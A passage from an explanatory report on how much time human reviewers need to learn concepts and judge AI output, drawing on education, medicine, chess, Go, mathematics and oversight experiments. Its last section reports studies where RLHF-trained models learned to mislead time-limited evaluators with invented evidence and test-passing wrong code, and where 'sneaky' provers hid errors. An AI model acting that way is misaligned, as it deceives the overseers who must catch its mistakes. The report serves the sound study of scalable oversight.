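Measured learning curves flatten in the same way. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, students practised recognising or producing particular pitches. They got 65.6% right on the first attempt at a pitch, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Some of the later gain may not be learning, because few students practised a pitch 30 times and those who did may have been better to begin with.

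The power law describes the average of many people better than it describes any one of them. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort showed in 2000 that an exponential curve usually fits an individual's practice better. Shape of Code's *Power law of practice in software implementation* (2016) gives the exponential version as:

**T = ae<sup>−b(P−1)</sup> + c**

T is the time the task takes on attempt number P, and c is the time the person approaches with extensive practice. On this curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the gap between the person's current time and c, whereas on a power curve the fraction gets smaller with each attempt.

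Averaging can turn the first kind of curve into something like the second. Suppose two learners each start with 100 errors. One halves their errors in every session, and the other cuts theirs by a tenth. Their average falls from 100 to 70, then to 53, then to about 43, which are drops of 30%, 24% and 19%. The percentage drop in the average shrinks, even though each learner's stays constant, because the slow learner soon accounts for most of the remaining errors.

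*Refining the Law of Practice* compared a wider range of curves and found that a delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of experimental tasks. On such a curve, a person improves slowly at first and then exponentially. To predict when a particular reviewer will be ready, a manager should look at that reviewer's own progress, because the team's average could suggest long, slow improvement when some members have already finished learning and others have barely begun.

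### One new skill in a familiar subject

The most extensive data on how much practice a small skill takes come from teaching software. In 2023 Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University analysed 27 datasets covering 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to college, in subjects including mathematics, science, languages and computer science. The datasets divide each course into small skills, and every attempt at a task that uses a skill counts as one practice opportunity.

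Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, explain the statistical model behind the analysis. In simplified form it is:

**log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × earlier opportunities**

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Both the starting level and the learning rate can vary between students and between skills.

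The typical student answered about 65% of questions correctly at the first opportunity and needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%. Starting knowledge affected this number much more than learning rate did. A student a quarter of the way up the range of starting knowledge needed about 13 opportunities, while one three-quarters of the way up needed about four. For learning rате, the same two positions in the range corresponded to eight and seven opportunities. Koedinger and colleagues called this similarity in learning rates an "astonishing regularity".

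Lee and colleagues found that the second result depends on which attempts the model includes. Some students had practised a skill a handful of times and others several hundred times, so the model was comparing learning rates over very different amounts of practice. When they kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across datasets, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed.

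The paper doesn't settle on one explanation. The model may fit a straight line to progress that slows down, which would make the line steeper when it covers only early attempts. The amount of practice may also depend on performance, since much teaching software moves students on once they have mastered a skill.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same small spread in learning rates among more than 15,000 students in six mathematics topics, so the original result is unlikely to be a fluke of small samples. But they used the same model, so their replication doesn't answer Lee and colleagues' objection. They also work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software the students used.

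Even if students learned at equal rates, they could need different numbers of hours. Kung, in *The Mathematics of Growth Mindset*, points out that the model measures learning per attempt, so two students can have the same learning rate even if one takes twice as long over each attempt. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the model also leaves out what students learn from the initial instruction. A student who learns most of the material from the explanation and needs only a few problems can have the same measured rate as one who learns little from it and needs many.

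The finding about starting knowledge is the more secure of the two, and it helps explain why learning prerequisites takes so long. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course, found a similar pattern. Students with less preparation in mathematics started out knowing less about the mathematical topics, so they had more to learn, but they learned at nearly the same rate per attempt as everyone else.

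As a rough estimate, if each practice opportunity takes five minutes, a skill that needs seven opportunities takes 35 minutes, and the 20 hours spent on the concept in the earlier example is enough for about 34 such skills. The same concept would take about 11 hours for a reviewer whose background is good enough to need only four opportunities per skill, and about 37 hours for one who needs 13. Learning time can therefore differ by a factor of three between reviewers, even if they all learn at the same rate.

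The calculation is probably optimistic for oversight. The students already answered most questions correctly when they began, whereas a reviewer may know nothing about a new concept. A score of 80% is also a low standard for a judge. If a verdict depends on ten skills and the reviewer applies each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, they will get all ten right only about one time in nine.

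### A medical procedure

Medical training has a higher standard and a clearer test of success. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera through the large intestine to the caecum, at the far end. *Predictive factors affecting cecal intubation failure in colonoscopy trainees* followed four trainees through 2,050 procedures and counted a procedure as successful if the trainee reached the caecum within 15 minutes. The success rate rose from 62% in the first 50 procedures to about 93% by the 250th to 300th. All four trainees stayed above 90% after 250 procedures.

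At 20 to 30 minutes each, 250 procedures take roughly 100 hours with patients. The trainees kept getting faster after that, and their average time to reach the caecum fell from 8.7 minutes at 250 procedures to 6.6 minutes at 500. They became reliable long before they reached their full speed, so an organisation that judged them only by success rate would have missed much of their later improvement.

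Other studies give quite different totals. *A journey towards pediatric gastrointestinal endoscopy and its training*, a review, cites an earlier estimate that trainees need 140 procedures to reach a 90% success rate, and later estimates of more than 300. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define competence. In *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, one group of trainees took a median of 37 procedures to succeed in at least 90% of their latest 20 attempts without help. Under a different statistical test of competence, the same trainees took a median of 107. Anyone estimating how much practice a reviewer of AI work needs would likewise first have to decide what error rate is acceptable and how long a reviewer must stay below it.

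The trainees in these studies had already spent years in medical education, where they learned anatomy, learned to recognise common diseases and gained experience with patients. A hundred hours is how long it takes to add one demanding skill to that background, and someone who started without it would need far longer.

### A whole field

Chess is one of the few fields where researchers can compare how long people have spent learning with a precise measure of their skill, because players have numerical ratings. Gobet and Campitelli surveyed 104 players in Argentina, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, for *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (2007). They asked each player how many hours a week they had practised in every year of their chess career, and used old rating lists to find when the strongest players had reached master level.

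The 34 players with usable records practised for an average of 11,053 hours before becoming masters. At 20 hours a week, this takes more than ten years. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The average excludes these players, so it underestimates how long a typical beginner would need to reach master level, if they could reach that level. Players also reported their hours from memory, sometimes decades later, so individual figures may be very inaccurate.

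These results are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that 10,000 hours of practice make a person an expert. In 1973, Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master had spent roughly 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying the game, but they were describing only people who had already succeeded at one particular game. In Gobet and Campitelli's data, 10,000 hours is close to the average, but it is neither a minimum nor a guarantee. The average falls to 4,325 hours if only solitary study counts as practice, and by that measure the slowest master needed 22 times as many hours as the fastest.

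Practice matters, but it doesn't explain much of the difference between chess players. In Gobet and Campitelli's survey, eight measures, including hours of practice and whether a player had ever had a coach, accounted for 34% of the variation in ratings. An earlier study by Charness and colleagues found 55% with the same eight measures, and a later one, with slightly different measures, found 39% in one group of players and 28% in another. Burgoyne (2019) also concluded from chess data that serious study and other experience are important but that other factors must matter too. Starting age appears to be one of them, since players who took up chess seriously when they were younger reached higher peak ratings, even after allowing for their total experience.

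The survey also suggests how slowly players improve at a high level. A tenfold increase in the hours a player had spent practising with others went with an increase of 243 rating points, a little more than the gap between one class of player and the next. At that rate, a player with 100 hours of practice would need 900 more to gain 243 points, and another 9,000 to gain the same number again.

Learning a concept therefore takes far less time if one already knows the field than if one has to learn the field first. The database engineer in the earlier example may need an afternoon or a few days to learn a new way of keeping copies of a database consistent, while the biologist might need years before they could judge whether the method is safe. If the engineer is available, spending a larger oversight budget on training the biologist would be a poor use of money. But if an AI system produces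 work that depends on both databases and biology, few people may have already spent the years that both fields require. An organisation can fit hours of study into a review schedule but not years, so it has to hire such people beforehand.

### Learning without a textbook or an answer key

All these learners were studying things that other people already knew how to teach. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, Koedinger's co-author Paulo Carvalho says the software created favourable conditions because students answered questions actively and got immediate feedback. Someone had divided the subject into small skills, written problems for each one and supplied the correct answers. Trainee doctors have supervisors and established procedures, and chess players have books, coaches and opponents who exploit their mistakes.

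A reviewer who meets a concept that an AI system has just invented may have no textbook or exercises, and possibly no source of correct answers except the AI. Without reliable feedback, the reviewer could practise a mistake and become faster and more confident at making it. The estimate of seven opportunities should therefore not serve as a forecast for new concepts unless an organisation can provide teaching of similar quality.

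The curves also measure how well people perform a task themselves, but an overseer has to judge someone else's work. These skills can take different amounts of time to learn. A person who could not have written a program may still notice that it deletes the wrong file, and a good programmer may be bad at finding faults in other people's code.

One study of medical training measured judgement separately from performance. *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* followed 22 advanced trainees learning to remove growths from the lining of the bowel. By the end of their training, nine had reached the required standard in assessing the shape of a growth, but only three had reached it in cutting one out. Assessing a growth seems to have been easier to learn than removing one, but more than half of these already experienced doctors had still not reached the required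 standard in assessment.

This is only partly encouraging for oversight, because the trainees were judging something in front of them that experts already knew how to classify. A doctor who reviews a colleague's operation must also notice what the colleague overlooked, and a doctor who can classify a growth correctly might still miss it.

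## How well have people learned from AI, and how fast?

A reviewer may be able to learn an AI's concept without a textbook, by studying examples of the AI using it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They then kept the concepts that seemed new to people and tested whether the players could learn them.

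### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses moves using a neural network and a search. The network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and the search uses these estimates to explore lines of play many moves ahead. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. The further a position's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

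They found the directions by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had explored and rejected. If a concept explains the preference, it should be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. Let z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> those at the same step of a rejected one. The direction v is then the solution to:

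**minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t**

The quantity ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small makes most of them zero, which removes information irrelevant to the concept. For a plan that works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

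The researchers first tried the approach on concepts that already had labels. Directions for the presence of a particular piece satisfied the inequality at least 95% of the time on positions held back for testing. Directions for the concepts that Stockfish, another chess program, uses to evaluate positions satisfied it about 75% of the time.

Many of the concepts the researchers found in AlphaZero's own play were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so they filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, chosen because it agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This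 filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and derived a set of basic directions from each. They then measured how accurately each set could reconstruct the direction for a concept:

**novelty = error using the human games − error using AlphaZero's games**

A concept passed only if this value was positive for every number of basic directions used. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares games, so it may pass an idea that grandmasters already know but that rarely appears in human games.

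### What four grandmasters learned

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion, and Gukesh won the title the following year. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and part of the calculation behind them, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

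Schut and colleagues reported the scores anonymously, as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept involved placing one's own pieces well while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed, so in one later line White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Before studying, the grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept. Afterwards they called the bishop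 move "clever" and solved two of the four new ones.

The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no control group of players who attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so it is hard to rule out that the second set was easier.

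Another useful control group would have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for people, so it is unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or a more general habit, such as considering moves that break the usual rules. The scores may also understate what they learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

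The players had a fixed amount of time to learn, and Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might have given them deeper insights. Each player took only one test afterwards, so the results don't show how much more study a player would have needed to solve nearly every puzzle, or how much they remembered a month later.

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023), one of the study's authors, said that coaches of players this strong spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new thing. By that standard the gains came quickly. Kim also said there were some concepts that no player learned, though each concept may have been shown to only one or two players. Learning was much slower for Kim, who lacks a grandmaster's background and spent "hours, if not days" trying to understand one concept.

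The study makes it likely that people can learn some concepts that first appeared in an AI. It can't show what share of an AI's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded nearly all the candidates, mostly for being hard to teach.

### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have had years to learn from AI. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a program stronger than any human. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than the new moves played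 before AlphaGo.

This is stronger evidence of learning than four grandmasters can provide, because it covers a whole profession and the improvement followed a long period with little change. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because some of the improvement could be memorisation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game, and that younger players improved more than older ones. Go always starts from an empty board, so early positions recur and players can memorise a program's answers to them.

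These were professionals who could study for years with programs that would evaluate any move they proposed, but some of AlphaGo's play remained hard to absorb. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee astonished commentators. Seven years later, Kim said that people could perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but still didn't know how to generalise it.

### Mathematicians check first and understand later

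A mathematician can sometimes confirm an AI's result completely without understanding why it is true. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the map.

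On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The counterexample is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

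The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to check but, in its original form, looked like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, but all of them cancel.

Other people had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao reworked into more elementary terms. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Three different pairs of factors therefore multiply to the same cubic. If the pair's scale is fixed and its factors share no root, a small change to the pair always changes the product, because the linear factor's root stays far enough from the quadratic's roots to be identified. So the multiplication can be undone near any such pair,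 but not overall.

To turn this into a counterexample, Tao had to restrict the map to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He confirmed by calculation that one choice of slice works, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. A computer could check the result at once, but Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still found part of it puzzling a day later, even with other people's explanations to build on.

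An AI's proof about the unit distance problem took more expertise to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and came to believe that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified, along with their individual reflections, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

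OpenAI had asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check the proof because he knew the kind of number theory it used. He wrote that it didn't take him long to convince himself it was correct. W. T. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he didn't have the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Gowers presumably learns quickly, so this fits the finding from educational software that starting knowledge matters more than learning rate.

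Gowers proposed measuring how hard a proof is for experts to find as roughly 2<sup>k</sup> + t, where k is the number of bits of hints an expert needs and t is the time the expert then takes to reconstruct the proof. Here k resembles R(c), the information a learner still has to take in before they can represent a concept. Gowers guessed that an expert would need fairly few hints to find this proof, because many of its ideas were already in the literature. That may also be why specialists could follow it quickly.

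Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the final argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. If a few extra pages could deter experts from checking a result on one of the best-known problems in combinatorics, perhaps no one would carefully read a routine AI result of the same length.

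The group improved the proof as they came to understand it. Will Sawin, for example, saw that one prime number was enough where the AI had used many. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. If she is right, understanding the result took about as much work as it would have taken the right team to discover it. Hindsight may have influenced her estimate, since Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and made no progress.

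Wood also warned that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Computer checking reduces this danger but still involves people. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the unit distance proof written in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That version still relied on two earlier theorems, whose statements people compared with the original sources by hand.

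### More results than readers

Mathematicians may accept a result before they have worked through it. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, is false. The paper was dated 25 October and came with a Lean proof. By 28 October two researchers had posted versions meant to be simpler. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), a blog post published that day, treated the hypothesis as false although the post's author had not verified the proof. It advised readers who wanted to understand the proof to start with one of the simpler versions.

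Experts can't give every result this much attention. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts in one night, solving 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expected that processing them all would take a while. One specialist spending a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years. Many specialists can share the work, but as Gowers's case illustrates, even an outstanding mathematician may be unable to take over a paper from a neighbouring field.

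Some researchers now spend their time mainly on making sense of what AI produces. In November, Song (2026), with Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman, posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a whole network. AI generated the main ideas, and the three authors described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Later readers benefit because they can start from the simplified version.

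Other authors may skip this step. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of that possibility. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worried that such authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. They limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public with authors' names attached, and allowed authors and reviewers to use language models.

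Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute talk that covers the main ideas and difficulties and reflects the author's own understanding. Reviewers can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The public list of STOC submissions reached 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours per person if the 99 committee members divided them equally.

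Seven hours is not much time to spend for some evidence that a person understands each paper, and reviewers don't have to watch every video. But a recorded talk is a weak test, because authors may use AI to organise it and prepare the slides, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions. Someone who had rehearsed an AI's explanation might pass without being able to find an error in the proof.

### AI tutors

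AI might also make its own work easier to understand by teaching people. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students worked through problems with instructors. Each of the 194 Harvard physics students in the trial took one lesson each way. They learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, an advantage of between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation would move an average student above about 84% of the comparison group. Students also spent less time with the tutor, a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 in class.

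Learning twice as much in 49 minutes as in 60 means learning almost two and a half times as fast. At that rate, the concept that took 20 hours in the earlier example would take about eight. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a new AI concept, because the researchers gave the tutor worked solutions written by people who already understood the physics, and they tested students straight after short lessons.

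*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller benefit from a second trial, which involved 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model tutored some pupils in mathematics by text chat, and human tutors approved each message. These pupils later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped only by human tutors.

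AI can also weaken learning when it does the work for the student. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127%. It largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

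*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is the trial closest to software review, and it had a similar result. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished roughly two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. They fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways too.

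A reviewer with 54 seconds per action has a strong incentive to ask an AI for the answer instead of a lesson. An organisation that wants reviewers to learn from an AI tutor would probably have to set aside time for lessons and choose a tutor that makes reviewers do some of the work. None of these trials tested whether people could learn a concept that only the AI understood, which they could not have checked against what they already knew.

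### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose a different way to make AI concepts easier to learn, by giving them names. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words often fit a machine's concepts badly. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

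The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their first demonstrations, new words let a user control how long a model's answers were and how much they varied. People already understood both ideas, so these experiments taught human concepts to a model, whereas an overseer needs to learn the model's concepts.

In a second paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved as intended. Some explanations passed even though they seemed unrelated to the concept when people read them, so an explanation could pass this test and still teach an overseer nothing. To find out whether a new word helps people, researchers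 would have to test people, as Schut and colleagues did with chess puzzles.

Learning a concept's name also doesn't give people the knowledge behind it. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time. Kim could give that definition in under a minute, but said that listeners would have to learn a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood it. Kim expects the gap to be wider with machines, which don't share even basic human experiences such as having a family or wanting to survive. A reviewer who gets a short definition of a machine's concept could likewise still have most of the learning to do.

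## What happens to people's judgement of AI work when time is short?

A reviewer who has had no time to learn a concept usually still has to approve or reject the work that uses it. Researchers have tested how accurate such hurried judgements are by limiting how long people could look at AI output on tasks with known right answers. The most dangerous mistake for oversight is a *false approval*, which means accepting wrong output.

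### Training a model on hurried approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build an automatic score that imitates them, and train the model to score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval.

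In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

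| Task | What the training rewarded | Time limit | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after training | False approvals, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Predicted ratings of arguments on this task | 3 minutes | 57.1%, then 41.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passage questions | Predicted preferences of public chatbot users | 3 minutes | 59.2%, then 51.8% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
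| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 68.7%, then 54.3% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators who scored 41.5% would have done better by guessing, which is right half the time when there are two answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

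The programming task shows how this happened. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Passing those tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with only 0.49 for actual correctness. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that could pass every test an evaluator thought of, although it had no access to those tests. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied even more on their tests.

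People with little time look for signs of correctness they can check quickly, such as passed tests, a consistent argument or a quotation that seems to support the answer. These signs are normally useful because correct work tends to have them. But training rewards whatever wins approval, and producing these signs may be easier for a model than doing the task. On the passage questions, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for wrong answers and backed them with convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

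Lack of time may not be the main cause, because the experiment never varied the time limit. The ratings behind the first row of the table came from people who had no time limit, yet training on those ratings produced the largest fall in accuracy. The programmers also submitted their verdicts with about 40 seconds left on average, so more time might have helped only those who could think of something else to test.

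Wen and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content, wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy most when they were nearly correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, with much of the increase on trials where the AI was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

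### Solutions that are quick to check

AI work can become hard to check simply because training does nothing to keep it clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) began by rewarding a model only for getting the right answers to school mathematics problems. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, even though nobody had rewarded the model for persuading anyone.

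The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the *prover*, wrote solutions in two roles. It got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it had to learn to catch subtler errors.

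To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They left out four people who did no better than chance. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

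The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round, which for wrong solutions means more false approvals. The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected this result, because everyone saw the rounds in the same order. One sneaky solution was for a problem asking how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. The solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons would be enough, but the other steps look normal.

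The method needed problems with known answers. It also failed when the verifier had only about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and when the two had equal computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier far weaker than the prover may be unable to check the prover's work at all, which would seriously limit oversight of very capable systems.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The solutions appeared more legible and accuracy didn't suffer, but the paper doesn't measure how much this helps people, which it leaves to future studies.

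### More minutes or more knowledge

Given another minute, anyone who can divide would probably catch the paint error. But a judge who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will miss it however long they look. The experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* included both kinds of difficulty. People answered multiple-choice questions alone or with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but people had only five minutes. Others came from practice exams, many in specialised subjects, and had no time limit.

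| Who answered | Story questions, 5-minute limit | Exam questions, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the assistant | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with enough time or expertise (published estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

Time seems to explain most of the gap on the stories, since people who could read without a time limit got 93.5% right. The exam-takers had as much time as they wanted and still got 43% wrong without help, and to do better they would have had to learn the subject first.

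Readers asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and then checked the passage, which let them spend their few minutes on the right paragraph. Exam-takers could ask the same question in several ways and look for contradictions, but they sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little to check them. The study didn't report false approvals directly, but when the combined vote of people using the assistant was at maximum confidence, it was wrong on 12% of story questions and 19% of exam questions.

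These figures come from four people per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone. One of those excluded, apparently a gifted speed-reader, got 89% of the story questions right in five minutes, so how tight a time limit is can depend on the judge.

An organisation could find out whether its judges need more time to review or more time to learn by pointing to the faulty step and asking whether it is wrong. If a judge sees the mistake at once, they needed more time to find it, which adds to the review time r<sub>i</sub> in the earlier inequality. If they still can't see it, they need the learning time L<sub>k</sub>.

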